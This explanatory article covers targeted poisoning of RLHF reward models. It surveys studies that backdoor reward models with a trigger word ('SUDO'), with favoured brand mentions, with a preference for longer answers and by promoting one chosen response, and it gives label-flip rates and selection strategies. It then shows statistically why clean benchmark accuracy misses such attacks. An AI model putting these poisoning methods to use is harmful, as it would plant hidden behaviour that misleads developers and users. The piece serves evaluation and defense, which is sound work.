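# Why clean accuracy on reward-model benchmarks misses targeted poisoning

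## Reward models, preference tests and targeted poisoning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers fit the reward model to those choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. Anyone who can distort the reward model therefore has some influence over the language model trained with it.

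In targeted poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the reward model misjudges content the attacker chose and behaves normally elsewhere. Developers usually vet a reward model by counting how often it agrees with people on comparisons held back from training, but poisoning studies report tampered models that still pass this test.

### From preference pairs to scores

Training starts from preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses. A person, or sometimes another AI model, has labelled one of the responses as preferred. Developers typically take a copy of a language model and replace its final layers, which predict the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*).

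The training rule goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one is the margin, m. A margin of zero means even odds. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of the following loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

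loss = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m))

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the annotator prefers the response that recommends blotting to the one that recommends scrubbing. Early in training, the reward model might give blotting 0.4 and scrubbing 1.2. The margin m is then −0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 31%, and the loss is 1.17. The next training step raises the score for blotting and lowers the score for scrubbing, in proportion to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.69 here. Much later, the scores might be 1.7 and −0.3. The margin is now 2.0, the probability is 88%, the loss is 0.13, and 1 − σ(m) is only 0.12. The formula doesn't depend on why the annotator chose a label, so if the label were swapped for any reason, training would raise the score for scrubbing and lower the score for blotting in the same way.

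### How the scores steer the policy

The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of training prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. The penalty helps preserve abilities the model already had. Reward models can also be used without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

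The formula above depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of both carpet responses leaves the margin, the probability and the loss unchanged. A reward model could therefore score every answer about cooking near 10 and every answer about tax near −3 without increasing its training loss. Such an offset doesn't change which policy is best either, because the policy chooses the responses, not the prompts.

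Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untampered test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. It ignores the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. Accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure even without an attacker. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, treat σ(m) as the reward model's confidence and argue that accuracy on a fixed test set can hide weaknesses that show up as falling confidence when typos or format changes disturb the text. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

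### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Much of the public testing of reward models uses two benchmarks led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response, so random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor, which has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, a format known as best-of-four, and random guessing scores 25%.

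| Benchmark | Category | Prompts | What sets the preferred response apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | It is the better answer to an open-ended request |
| RewardBench | Chat Hard | 456 | It follows the instruction where a plausible rival goes astray |
| RewardBench | Safety | 740 | It refuses a dangerous request, or helps with one that only sounds dangerous |
| RewardBench | Reasoning | 1,431 | Its code or mathematics is correct |
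| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | It is free of factual errors |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| RewardBench 2 | Math | 183 | Its solution is correct |
| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a rubric for that kind of request requires |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | It stays on the question |
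| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers |

The headline scores are averages of averages. In RewardBench, the four categories in the table count equally regardless of size, and a fifth score, Prior Sets, which comes from the test sets of older preference datasets, counts half. The top model in the original paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets. Its published overall score of 89.0 is the sum of the first four scores and half the fifth, divided by 4.5. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together carry the same weight as the 984 coding pairs.

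RewardBench 2 takes a plain average of its six categories. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users of AI models, which makes it less likely that they were in a reward model's training data. The Ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Ties is the only part of either headline score that depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order.

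Reward models score lower when they must pick the right response from four than when they choose between two. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench 2 without the Ties subset. The model picked the right response out of four 87.6% of the time. When Nandakishore split the same material into pairs, it got 95.0% of them right. If the three comparisons needed to pick one response from four were independent, 95% accuracy on each would give about 86% (0.95³), which is close to the measured 87.6%.

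The standard version of that model led the RewardBench 2 table at publication with 84.1, with category scores from 66.3 on precise instruction following to 98.4 on Focus. Its developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that an experimental version trained on more data scored 86.5, and 97.8 on the original RewardBench. Reported scores have changed little since. *Skill-RM* (2026), in which a language model consults written criteria and tools before it judges, reached 85.0, or 86.0 with extra material for individual test items. In October 2026, Nandakishore found that Skywork-Reward-V2 was still the highest-ranked open model of its type and size on a snapshot of the leaderboard.

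Even without poisoning, a reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the quality of the policies trained on those models. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to track later performance better, and found that its scores track performance well in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, they found that the outcome also depends on whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same base model.

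### Why human preference data caps accuracy

On data about individual people's preferences, even strong reward models often score between 70 and 77%. Most of the leading classifiers in the original RewardBench paper scored 71 to 75 on Prior Sets. On PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, the standard Skywork model scored 77.3 and its experimental version 79.8. Earlier open reward models mostly scored around 60 to 64 on PPE.

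Much of the shortfall comes from disagreement among annotators. Suppose three in four people prefer response A to response B, and the test set records the choice of one person drawn at random. A reward model that always scores A higher will be right 75% of the time on such pairs, and no model can do better except by luck. Lambert and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the highest achievable accuracy at 60 to 70% for two widely used datasets, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The limit is higher for the main RewardBench categories, where models can score in the high nineties, because the benchmark's builders looked for pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response, such as a bug in the other one's code.

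### Noise, sabotage and targeted poisoning

Preference data contains wrong labels even without an attacker, because annotators get tired, misread a response or click the wrong button. These random errors weaken the preferences a reward model learns but seldom reverse them. If 90% of careful annotators would prefer the better response and 10% of all labels flip at random, the better response still wins 82% of the recorded comparisons.

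General sabotage means flipping enough labels to spoil the whole reward model. In the same example, flipping 60% of all labels would leave the better response with only 42% of the recorded wins, so the reward model would learn to rank worse responses above better ones. An ordinary accuracy test would immediately reveal this.

Targeted poisoning concentrates the damage. In an invented dataset of 100,000 pairs, 500 concern one medicine. An attacker who flips 400 of those 500 labels changes 0.4% of the data, which may be less than ordinary carelessness would change. But the better response now wins only 26% of the time in the medicine pairs, and their ideal margin falls from about +2.2 to −1.0. If the 400 flips were spread at random across the dataset, about two would affect the medicine pairs. The calculation assumes that the reward model can tell the medicine pairs from the others and learn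 a separate rule for them. Experiments are needed to measure how well real models do this.

### What an attacker can target

The target is whatever the attacker wants the reward model to misjudge. It can be in the prompt, the response, or the conversation's subject and participants.

A trigger is a word or phrase in the prompt that activates the fault. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which builds on an attack that Rando and Tramèr published in 2023, gives the example of a question about which US state grows the most peaches. The reward model scores California, the correct answer, above Georgia. Adding one meaningless word to the end of the prompt reverses the order, though neither response has changed. Because both responses share the prompt, the trigger has to change how the reward model compares them. Raising or lowering both scores equally would not affect the ranking.

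In a favoured-content attack, the attacker wants the reward model to give a higher score to any response that contains certain content, such as a mention of a brand or a particular claim. This can be modelled as a bonus added to the honest score. If both responses in a pair contain the content, the bonus cancels out, so it can affect the ranking only when exactly one does. It then changes the winner only if it exceeds the difference between the honest scores.

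An attacker who targets a topic or a group of users needs no special trigger word. The reward model might score the worse advice higher whenever the question concerns vaccines, or whenever the user writes in a particular language. Because such prompts occur naturally, ordinary users will set off the fault without knowing it. An ordinary test set may also contain some of these prompts, though it is unlikely to contain an arbitrary trigger.

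### Who could tamper

Annotators can mislabel the pairs they receive. Dataset contributors have more freedom because they supply the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Large collections draw on many contributors. Liu and colleagues, for example, gathered their training pairs from more than 40 public sources, then used people and AI models to filter out poor labels. A reward model's publisher controls all of its training. Razin and colleagues note that developers can pick a public reward model instead of training one, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* warns that poisoned models could spread this way through public repositories. One compromised release could spread widely, since Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models they examined on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

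## What poisoned reward models scored on clean and on targeted tests

To test targeted poisoning fairly, researchers train one reward model on untouched data and another on a poisoned version of the same data. They then run both models on ordinary pairs and on pairs that contain the target. The unpoisoned model shows what each score would have been without the attack.

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 report all four numbers, and a fourth shows some of them only in graphs. Their reward models are small and now old. They are derived from LLaMA, Llama 2 and FLAN-T5 and have 3 to 13 billion parameters.

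### A secret word in the prompt

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make reward models prefer harmful responses whenever the prompt ended with the word SUDO. They started from roughly 42,500 pairs of responses in an Anthropic dataset, where annotators had picked the less harmful response in each pair. Depending on the experiment, they poisoned between 212 pairs (0.5% of the data) and 4,253 pairs (10%) by adding SUDO to the prompt and swapping the labels. They trained reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

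They tested on about 2,200 held-out pairs twice, once unchanged and once with SUDO at the end of every prompt. Both times, the right answer was the response the original annotator had preferred.

Without poisoning, the 7B model got 73.1% of the ordinary pairs and 73.3% of the SUDO pairs right, so the word alone had no effect. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it got 74.5% of the ordinary pairs right but only 42.5% of the SUDO pairs. With 10% poisoned, it got 74.1% of the ordinary pairs and 27.2% of the SUDO pairs right. Both poisoned models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on the SUDO pairs, so they preferred the harmful response in most of them. At 10% the reversal was almost complete, since reversing all the model's ordinary judgements would have given a score of 25.9%.

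The first 212 poisoned pairs lowered accuracy on SUDO pairs by 31 points. Increasing the number of poisoned pairs twentyfold lowered it by another 15. Beyond 5% poisoning, adding more poisoned pairs made little difference.

The results for the 13B models were similar. The unpoisoned model scored 76.6% on ordinary pairs and 76.3% on SUDO pairs. At 0.5% poisoning the scores were 75.0% and 45.1%, and at 10% they were 75.2% and 28.4%.

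Rando and Tramèr list 17 poisoned 7B models with the SUDO trigger, and all 17 scored higher on ordinary pairs than the unpoisoned one, with scores from 73.3% to 74.8%. This is more likely because the single unpoisoned run came out a little low than because poisoning improves a reward model. Among the 13B models, five of the six poisoned ones scored below the unpoisoned one. With 2,200 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 74% is about 0.9 points, and chance differences between training runs add to that. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of clean accuracy, but it couldn't have detected a loss of half a point.

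For some of the 17 models, the attacker chose which pairs to poison more deliberately. One strategy was to tamper only with prompts about murder. At 3% poisoning, the resulting reward model scored 73.7% on ordinary pairs and 30.2% on SUDO pairs. The test covered harmful requests of every kind, so the trigger's effect extended well beyond murder. At 0.5% poisoning, the same strategy was much weaker, and the model scored 54.4% on SUDO pairs. Choosing the most harmful conversations to tamper with gave no clear advantage over choosing at random. Rando and Tramèr also tried six other triggers, from a lone dollar sign to strings that look like passwords, and found similar trends.

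### A brand or a cause in the response

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used no trigger word. They wanted reward models to favour any response that mentioned a chosen name in a chosen tone, such as praise for Coca-Cola or criticism of Pfizer. They tried a positive and a negative tone for each of these names and four others: Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees. PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote replies that stayed close to the preferred ones in the original data but mentioned the name in the chosen tone.

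The researchers poisoned two public datasets. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs (4.6%) to the 44,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an assistant, and 3,500 (1%) to the 349,000 pairs in SHP, which derives its preferences from Reddit votes. Every reward model started from FLAN-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters.

On about 2,300 ordinary test pairs from HH-RLHF, the clean reward model scored 71.8%, and the poisoned ones also averaged 71.8%. On SHP, the clean model scored 72.6% and the poisoned ones averaged 72.7%. The SHP result is the most precise evidence so far that a targeted attack can leave clean accuracy intact, because the test set has about 18,000 pairs and the standard error is about 0.3 points.

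The test for damage paired each doctored reply with the original preferred reply. The clean HH-RLHF model scored the doctored reply higher in 22.2% of these pairs, and the poisoned models did so in 87.8%. The training data had paired doctored replies only with replies that annotators had rejected or with replies that mentioned the same name in the opposite tone, never with the original preferred replies.

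On SHP, poisoning raised the share from 64.7% to 89.8%. The clean model's share was already high, perhaps because a language model had written the doctored reply and a Reddit user had written the other one. Poisoning raised the share by 25 points on SHP and by 66 on HH-RLHF. The poisoned models had similar shares on both datasets, so testing them alone would have made the two attacks look equally strong.

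The fault also depended on what the reply said about the name. When the attacker wanted praise, the poisoned HH-RLHF models scored the praising reply above the original in 95.2% of pairs, against 30.5% for the clean model. When the reply criticised the same name, these poisoned models scored the original higher in 82.0% of pairs, close to the clean model's 86.1%. A tester who suspected a problem with Coca-Cola but tried only critical replies would have found almost nothing. Criticism was somewhat harder to implant. When the attacker wanted criticism, the poisoned HH-RLHF models scored the critical reply above the original in 80.4% of pairs, against 13.9% for the clean model.

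### Longer answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, targeted response length, which differs in almost every pair. Companies often charge for language models by the amount of text, so an attacker who makes answers longer also makes them more expensive. The researchers used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels which of two responses is less harmful, and flipped 5% of those labels without changing any text. Their method, RankPoison, avoids pairs whose two responses get very different safety scores from a clean reward model. From the remaining pairs in which the longer response was labeled more harmful, it flips those with the largest difference in length.

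In this study, poisoning a reward model built on LLaMA 7B raised the share of test pairs in which the longer response scored higher from 41.52% to 50.17%. The unpoisoned model had favored shorter responses, and poisoning removed that preference. This change is much smaller than those the SUDO and brand attacks produced, but clean accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the safer response higher, still fell from 69.92% to 68.95%.

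The result was nearly the same for a 13B model, whose clean accuracy fell from 70.15% to 68.94%. On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, clean accuracy went up slightly, from 60.17% to 60.87%, while the share of pairs won by the longer response rose from 42.57% to 53.11%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned 7B model. They removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that flipped labels are hard to fit, and trained again. Clean accuracy recovered fully, to 69.93%, 0.01 points above the unpoisoned model. But the retrained model still scored the longer response higher in 49.45% of pairs, so the repair had undone less than a tenth of the attack's effect.

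For comparison, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels at random among pairs where the longer response had lost. The resulting reward model's clean accuracy was 69.86%, nearly identical to the unpoisoned model's, but the policy they later trained with it gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the baseline.

### A single chosen response

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, many of the same researchers (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) then targeted a single response. They picked the one that a clean reward model scored lowest and flipped labels so that it would outscore the others, which they call promotion. They also tested the reverse, lowering the score of the response that the clean model scored highest.

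Flipping 0.3% of the labels (about 90) in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF gave a 100% success rate in both directions with LLaMA 7B. The dataset made the attack easier because it repeats a limited set of prompts and responses, so the attacker could find many pairs that resembled the chosen response.

Wu and colleagues measure stealth by how much overall test accuracy falls. For the language model they report "minimal accuracy degradation", but they show it only in a graph of a single training run. Their standard is also lenient, because they argue that people disagree so much about preferences that even a fall of more than 10 points need not make anyone distrust the data.

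The same attacks were also run on reward models outside language, with five training runs each. One experiment used 4,500 training pairs and 500 test pairs from Amazon product reviews. Before poisoning, a small neural network scored 92.3% on the test pairs and a simpler linear model scored 91.5%. To succeed every time, the attacker needed to flip 5% of the labels against the neural network and 10% against the linear model. Test accuracy hardly changed in either case. Choosing between the models by clean accuracy would have favored the neural network, which was easier to poison.

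A few people can supply a 5% dose of poisoned data. According to Wu and colleagues, only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 pairs in the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it.

### When clean accuracy did fall

Wang and colleagues report the clearest losses in clean accuracy. It fell to 65.76%, about 4 points below the unpoisoned model, when they left out the step that avoids pairs with a big difference in safety. It fell to 65.40% when they kept the step but used a different model to judge which pairs to avoid, as an attacker without a clean reward model might have to do. The length preference was slightly stronger in both cases.

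Only a developer who knew what the unpoisoned model would have scored could have noticed the drop in accuracy. A score of 65% is unremarkable for human preference data, and the same method applied to Anthropic's data gave a clean model that scored 60%. The researchers could measure the drop because they had trained an unpoisoned model for comparison, which a developer with only the poisoned dataset can't do.

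Another experiment used the word "How" at the start of a question as a trigger to make the reward model prefer longer answers. Among pairs with the trigger, the share in which the longer response scored higher rose from 32.89% to 64.82%, while among the other pairs it barely changed. The accuracy of safety judgements on the "How" pairs also fell, from 70.97% to 60.15%, though the attack wasn't designed to reduce it. On the other pairs, accuracy went from 69.72% to 70.09%.

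Unlike SUDO, "How" appears in ordinary test sets. The published figures imply that it opens nearly a fifth of the test pairs. On that estimate, the 11-point drop on "How" questions would have lowered accuracy over the whole test set by less than 2 points, from 69.9% to a little over 68%.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, flipping between 1% and 5% of the labels had little effect on clean accuracy, but the effect was less consistently small when they flipped more.

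These losses may depend on whether the reward model can distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones. The word SUDO marks the pairs that follow the attacker's rule, so the model can learn that rule and keep its ordinary one. Flipped labels on ordinary-looking pairs have no such marker, so the two rules compete. But none of the studies deliberately varied how closely poisoned pairs resembled clean ones, and they differ in too many other ways to confirm or rule out this explanation.

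### The results side by side

For targeted tests, Rando and Tramèr report accuracy, which falls when the attack works, while Baumgärtner and colleagues report how often the doctored reply wins, which rises. To make these results comparable, the last column of the table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response the attacker wanted, so 73.3% accuracy on SUDO pairs becomes 26.7%. Each arrow runs from the unpoisoned model's result to the poisoned model's, and all results are percentages.

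| Study and target | Base model and data | Test pairs | Data poisoned | Clean accuracy | Attacker's choice scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, SUDO | Llama 2 7B, Anthropic harmlessness | about 2,200 | 0.5 | 73.1 → 74.5 | 26.7 → 57.5 |
| Same | Same | about 2,200 | 10 | 73.1 → 74.1 | 26.7 → 72.8 |
| Same | Llama 2 13B, same data | about 2,200 | 0.5 | 76.6 → 75.0 | 23.7 → 54.9 |
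| Same | Same | about 2,200 | 10 | 76.6 → 75.2 | 23.7 → 71.6 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, name and tone | FLAN-T5 XL 3B, HH-RLHF | about 2,300 | 4.6 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 22.2 → 87.8 |
| Same | FLAN-T5 XL 3B, SHP | about 18,000 | 1 | 72.6 → 72.7 | 64.7 → 89.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, length | LLaMA 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | not stated | 5 | 69.92 → 68.95 | 41.52 → 50.17 |
| Same, only after "How" | Same | not stated | 5 | 69.72 → 70.09 (pairs without "How") | 32.89 → 64.82 |
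| Wu and colleagues, promoting one response | LLaMA 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | not stated | 0.3 | small fall, graph only | near 0 → 100 |

The last column can't be used to rank the attacks by strength because the tests differ in difficulty. Outscoring a reply that annotators preferred is harder than outscoring the shorter response, and Wu and colleagues needed to move only one response. Clean accuracy is easier to compare, and it changed by less than 2 points in every row with numbers.

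### Newer studies of policies and judges

More recent work uses newer models but mostly does not report how poisoned reward models score. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked policies, most of which they trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They targeted users who make violent requests in an angry tone. They tested six open base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B.

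Policies don't rank pairs in these tests, so they have no clean accuracy in the sense used here. The closest equivalent in GREAT is the unintended harm rate, the share of responses that were harmful across 200 prompts outside the target. The prompts were 150 requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data, some with an angry phrase attached, and 50 violent requests without an angry phrase. GPT-4.1 judged which responses were harmful.

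For Llama 3.1 8B, the unintended harm rate was 23.7% with 1% of the data poisoned and 28.1% with 10%. When violent requests came with angry phrases that the policy hadn't seen in training, it gave harmful responses 71.7% and 85.6% of the time, respectively.

The main results include no unpoisoned policy, so it's hard to tell how much of the 23.7% came from the attack. A policy that the researchers poisoned with SUDO is a partial substitute. Its training data contained no angry triggers, yet at 1% poisoning it answered 47.8% of the angry, violent requests harmfully, so much of the 71.7% might have occurred without any training on anger. GREAT is good evidence that poisoning can affect a whole group of users on newer base models, but weaker evidence that behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

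For Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, Dutta and colleagues also trained reward models on the poisoned data and used them in reinforcement learning. The attack also worked on the resulting policies, with success rates between 57.3% and 75.4% on unseen angry phrases. These results again describe the policies and don't show how well the reward models ranked ordinary pairs.

PoisonBench (2024) tests policies trained on tampered preference data. BadJudge (2025) tests language models that grade other models' answers, much as a reward model does. Neither repeats the comparison in the table, so the best figures on clean accuracy still come from 2023 and 2024.

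### Would a poisoned model keep its place on a leaderboard?

The language experiments measured clean accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. A developer choosing a finished reward model from a public repository is more likely to look at RewardBench or RewardBench 2. Those benchmarks cover code, mathematics and factual questions as well as safety, and a model could keep its accuracy on held-out pairs from its own dataset but score lower in some of these areas.

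RewardBench 2's best-of-four format might also make a small loss easier to see. If the comparisons behind each choice are independent, a drop in pairwise accuracy from 95% to 94% would lower the best-of-four score from about 86% to 83%.

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a 7B reward model with an implanted trigger reportedly scores 41.8 on RewardBench 2, far below the 84.1 of Skywork-Reward-V2. There is no matched clean model to compare it with, so we can't tell whether poisoning lowered the score. By the same rough calculation, 41.8 corresponds to about 75% accuracy on pairs, which would be ordinary for an older 7B model even without poisoning.

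Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a poisoned reward model and its clean counterpart on either leaderboard. The claim that poisoned models keep their leaderboard scores is therefore an extrapolation from tests on held-out data. It may well be right, particularly for a trigger that no benchmark contains.

The experiment wouldn't need much computing power. Wang and colleagues report that training a 7B reward model and a policy took about eight hours on eight GPUs. Rando and Tramèr have released their code and their most important models. A convincing version would need several clean and several poisoned training runs, because Rando and Tramèr's poisoned 7B models differed by as much as 1.5 points on ordinary pairs.

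There is already evidence that a language model can have a backdoor and still score well on a benchmark. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who exploit developers' desire for high scores. In some of its experiments, the benchmark contains poisoned labels, so a model earns points for the hidden behaviour. On one task with the open model Qwen2.5-3B, 100 poisoned training examples gave the attack a success rate of at least 99% in two scenarios. In three others, the success rate stayed below 8% even with 200 examples.

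## How small a targeted failure looks in an average score

When ordinary pairs and SUDO pairs were tested separately, accuracy was about 74% on the ordinary pairs and about 28% on the SUDO pairs. A single test on a mixed set gives only one average, and how much the failure lowers that average depends on the share of pairs that contain the target.

### The dilution formula

Let q be the share of test pairs that contain the target, a the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, and t its accuracy on target pairs. Then

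overall accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × t

An unpoisoned model that does equally well on both kinds of pair scores a overall. Subtracting the poisoned model's score from a gives the visible drop:

drop = q × (a − t)

Suppose a reward model is 74% accurate, and poisoning lowers its accuracy by 46 points, to 28%, but only on pairs that contain the target. If those pairs make up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy falls by 0.46 points, to 73.54%. A test set of 2,200 pairs would include 22 with the target. The unpoisoned model would get about 16 of those right and the poisoned one about 6, a loss of about ten correct answers out of more than 1,600.

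The formula assumes that poisoning doesn't change accuracy on ordinary pairs and that target pairs are no harder than others for a clean model. Both assumptions were roughly true of SUDO. If a clean model finds the target pairs harder, the gap should use its accuracy on those pairs in place of *a*.

The value of q depends on the test set, so it can be very different for the same reward model on other data. Razin and colleagues define accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of response pairs, and they warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the prompts used to train the policy differ from those in the benchmark. If a topic makes up 1% of a benchmark and 10% of the policy's training prompts, a drop of 0.46 points on the benchmark corresponds to a drop of 4.6 points on the training prompts.

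When the overall score is an average over categories, q is the weight of the target pairs in that average. RewardBench 2 weights its six categories equally, so ten target prompts would account for 1.04% of the overall score if they were among the 160 for precise instruction following, and 0.34% if they were among the 495 in the Focus category.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of all the pairs a developer could have used, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard statistics for this problem. For a test in which each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

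standard error = √[a × (1 − a) / n]

where n is the number of pairs. With a = 74% and n = 2,200, it is 0.94 points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which here means within 1.8 points. The drop of 0.46 points is half of one standard error. Counted in answers, the attack costs ten, while chance typically moves the total by about 21.

Comparing two models combines the uncertainty of both scores. If each model is scored on a separate set of 2,200 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, nearly three times the drop.

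Reward-model benchmarks often omit error bars. The main results table for RewardBench 2 gives scores to one decimal place with no margin of error. The leading model scores 84.1, with a standard error of about 1.1 points when calculated from the category scores and sizes that Malik and colleagues report, treating the Ties category as ordinary accuracy. Most of that error comes from three small categories, because each has fewer than 200 prompts but counts for a sixth of the average.

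*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's needs, does publish 95% confidence intervals. Each of its three domains has roughly 770 to 1,070 pairs, which gives a margin of error of 2.7 to 3.6 points either side of the score. That margin is small enough to separate many of the models it lists, but it is six to eight times the drop in the example.

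The simple formula for error bars can make them too narrow because it treats every pair as independent. Test sets often contain several pairs built on one prompt, and a model that misreads the prompt may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. With a standard error three times as large, a test needs nine times as many pairs for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

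### How many pairs would reveal the drop

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. It depends on the false-alarm rate the tester accepts. At the conventional 5% level, the tester reports a difference only if the two scores are more than 1.96 standard errors apart, a gap that two equally accurate models would show 5% of the time.

In the example, with 2,200 separate pairs for each model, the test's power is about 6%, so it would show a significant difference between a clean model and a poisoned one hardly more often than between two clean ones.

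Researchers commonly aim for 80% power. To reach it, the true difference must be 1.96 standard errors to clear the threshold plus another 0.84 so that chance pulls the result back below the threshold only 20% of the time. Setting the drop equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of the two models. With 74% and 73.54%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.387 / 0.0046², or about 144,000 pairs for each model. That is 48 times the size of RewardBench.

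If every test pair contains the target, p₂ is 28% and the same formula gives 15 pairs per model. The normal approximation is rough for so few pairs, and more cautious versions of the formula give 18 to 22. Someone who knows the target could write a test of that size in an afternoon.

The larger test would contain 1,440 target pairs (one percent of 144,000), nearly a hundred times as many as the targeted test needs. Their effect is hard to see only because the average mixes them with more than 142,000 other pairs, which add noise and no information about the attack.

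Other reasonable choices change the total, but it stays large. A test that looks only for falls in accuracy needs about 113,000 pairs per model. Even if the developer knew the clean model's true accuracy exactly, testing the suspect model would take about 72,000 pairs.

Cleaner labels would help more, because disagreement among annotators limits how far a reversal can lower the score. Suppose instead that a clean model gets 95% of pairs right, as strong models do on parts of RewardBench, and that poisoning reverses its judgement on target pairs, so that it gets 5% of those right. If target pairs make up 1% of the benchmark, this 90-point gap lowers the score by 0.9 points. Accuracy near 100% also varies less from sample to sample. Detecting the drop with 80% power would then take about 10,000 pairs per model, a fourteenth of the earlier figure but still more than three times the size of RewardBench.

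### Scoring both models on the same pairs

The calculation so far assumes a separate test set for each model. In practice, both models are usually tested on the same set, so Miller recommends comparing their results on each pair. This paired comparison removes the variation that arises because some pairs are hard for every model and others are easy. Zang and colleagues use paired tests for the same reason when they compare a reward model's confidence before and after an edit to the text.

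Only the pairs on which the models disagree carry information. When two reward models rank the same two responses differently, one of them is right and the other wrong. Write d for the share of pairs on which this happens. When the difference in accuracy is small, the number of pairs needed is close to

n = 2.80² × d / drop²

If the models disagree on 10% of pairs, about 37,000 pairs are enough, roughly a quarter of the 144,000 needed per model with separate tests. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 38% of pairs, and testing both on the same pairs would not reduce the number needed.

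Even the smaller number is far larger than the usual test set. If the two models disagree on 10% of 2,200 pairs, the clean model would be right on about 115 of those 220 and the poisoned model on about 105. A test of whether that split differs from chance would have about 10% power.

The assumed 10% disagreement rate may also be too low. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select training data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) repeatedly trained small reward models with the same settings. Two of these models, neither of them poisoned, ranked 15 to 19% of response pairs differently. At those rates, the comparison in the example needs 56,000 to 70,000 pairs. Larger models might agree more often.

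Most of this disagreement has nothing to do with the attack. If the clean and poisoned models agreed on every ordinary pair and differed only on the target, fewer than 4,000 pairs would be enough. A developer might come close to this by comparing one model before and after a small change, but two models trained separately will disagree on many pairs by chance.

### Training the same model twice

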